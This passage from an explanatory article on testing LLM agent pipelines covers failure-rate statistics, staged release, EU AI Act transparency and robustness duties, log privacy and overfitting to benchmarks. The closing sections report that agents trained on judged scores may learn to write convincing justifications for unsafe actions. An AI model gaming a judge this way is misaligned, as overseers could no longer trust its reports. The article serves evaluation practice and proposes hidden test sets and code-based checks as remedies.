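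As a rule of thumb for safety-critical uses, the survey suggests a catastrophic event rate below 0.1% on high-risk test scenarios. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, because a system that fails in 0.1% of runs would still have a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of getting through that many without one. If one run fails, the total needed rises to about 4,700.

The 0.1% limit is also a judgment call. A manufacturer with 5,000 requests a year could meet it and still approve five dangerous packs annually. A rate measured on deliberately difficult scenarios is likely to be higher than the rate in daily use, where most requests are easier.

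Qi and colleagues advise against using LLM judges for hard rules when ordinary code can enforce them. In the supplier check, a short script could look for the requested model number on the saved certificate page and block the approval if it's missing. This would have stopped the BX-40 report, because the page was about the BX-45. The script wouldn't stop a forged certificate, but it would give the same answer every time and cost almost nothing to run.

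The survey also divides release into stages. Engineers first replay known failures, then run stress tests in a sandbox where the agent can do no damage. Next, the system processes real requests but cannot act on them. Finally, it acts on a small share of live requests, and the old version returns automatically if violations rise. For the manufacturer, the third stage would mean that officers keep checking certificates by hand for a few months while the engineers compare the system's verdicts with theirs. This is slow, but it tests the system on requests that officers actually type.

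### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act (2024) makes some of this a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for certain sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, or as a safety component in some regulated products.

Article 13, on transparency, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose and limits, the accuracy and robustness found in testing, and known circumstances that could affect them. Where relevant, they must also include information that helps explain the output and describe how to collect and read the logs.

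Article 15 requires the system to maintain an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. It must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. This resilience requirement fits multi-agent pipelines well.

Neither article sets a minimum score. The provider chooses suitable accuracy metrics and declares the results in the instructions. The law leaves the details to technical standards, and a provider that follows the officially recognised ones is presumed to comply. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, for ways to measure accuracy and for specifications on robustness, but its request contains no general pass mark. One would be hard to set, since the same articles cover uses as different as exam grading and medical devices.

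The duties don't apply yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. Raza and colleagues (2025) had expected the Act to apply fully in 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The supplier check is probably not high-risk, because choosing a battery supplier isn't a listed purpose. The Chalmers chatbot only answers questions about policy and employees' own records, but Axetorn and colleagues point out that AI for recruitment and selection counts as high-risk. If a company used a similar design to screen applicants, Articles 13 and 15 would apply, and an average of 0.86 would not by itself satisfy either.

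### Privacy, budgets and tuning to the score

Improving a system's score on one property can lower its score on another. A complete trace helps investigators, but Qi and colleagues warn that logs can leak private information, and recommend removing sensitive details and restricting access. Removing too much can hide what investigators need. If the manufacturer's software deletes anything that looks like a serial number, it may delete "BX-45", the only sign of what went wrong. A better compromise is to keep the full trace under the strict limits on access and storage time suggested earlier, and keep a version without the sensitive details for longer.

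Checking the results of repeated runs may cost more than the runs themselves. At an assumed 50 cents each, 3,000 runs of the supplier check would cost $1,500. If a person needed ten minutes to check each verdict against the real certificate, the checking would take 500 hours. The engineers can avoid most of that work by building a reusable set of packs whose correct verdicts they already know. They would have to repeat the tests after every significant change to a model or prompt, so they need a continuing budget. To save money, they could reasonably replay a few hundred past failures after small changes and run the full test only after major ones, provided nobody quotes the old result for the new version.

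Reusing a test set also leads people to build for the test. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (2025) argues that optimising for benchmarks shapes what developers build, and proposes evaluating agents along four axes instead. Using more axes makes it harder to improve one score while letting everything else get worse, but a team can still tune a system to all four scores.

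Engineers can overstate a prompt's accuracy without being dishonest. If they try 20 prompts for the writer, each of which has a true accuracy of 90% in producing correct verdicts, and test each on a different random sample of 100 requests, the best will typically score about 95% by luck alone. Reporting that score would overstate the prompt's accuracy by about five points.

Tuning can also make a system worse. The judge in the Chalmers study lowered the relevance score when an answer cited its source, so a developer could raise the score by removing the citations. Employees would then lose the easiest way to check an answer. Qi and colleagues similarly warn that agents that learn from judged scores may learn to write convincing justifications for unsafe actions.

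Their remedies include hidden test questions, regular replacement of old ones, and fixed checks in code wherever a rule is clear enough. The manufacturer could set aside 500 requests that the engineers never see, and have someone outside the team run the chosen version on them once. If the score drops sharply, much of the earlier score came from tuning. After the engineers study and fix the failures, those 500 requests are no longer hidden, so the next version needs new ones.
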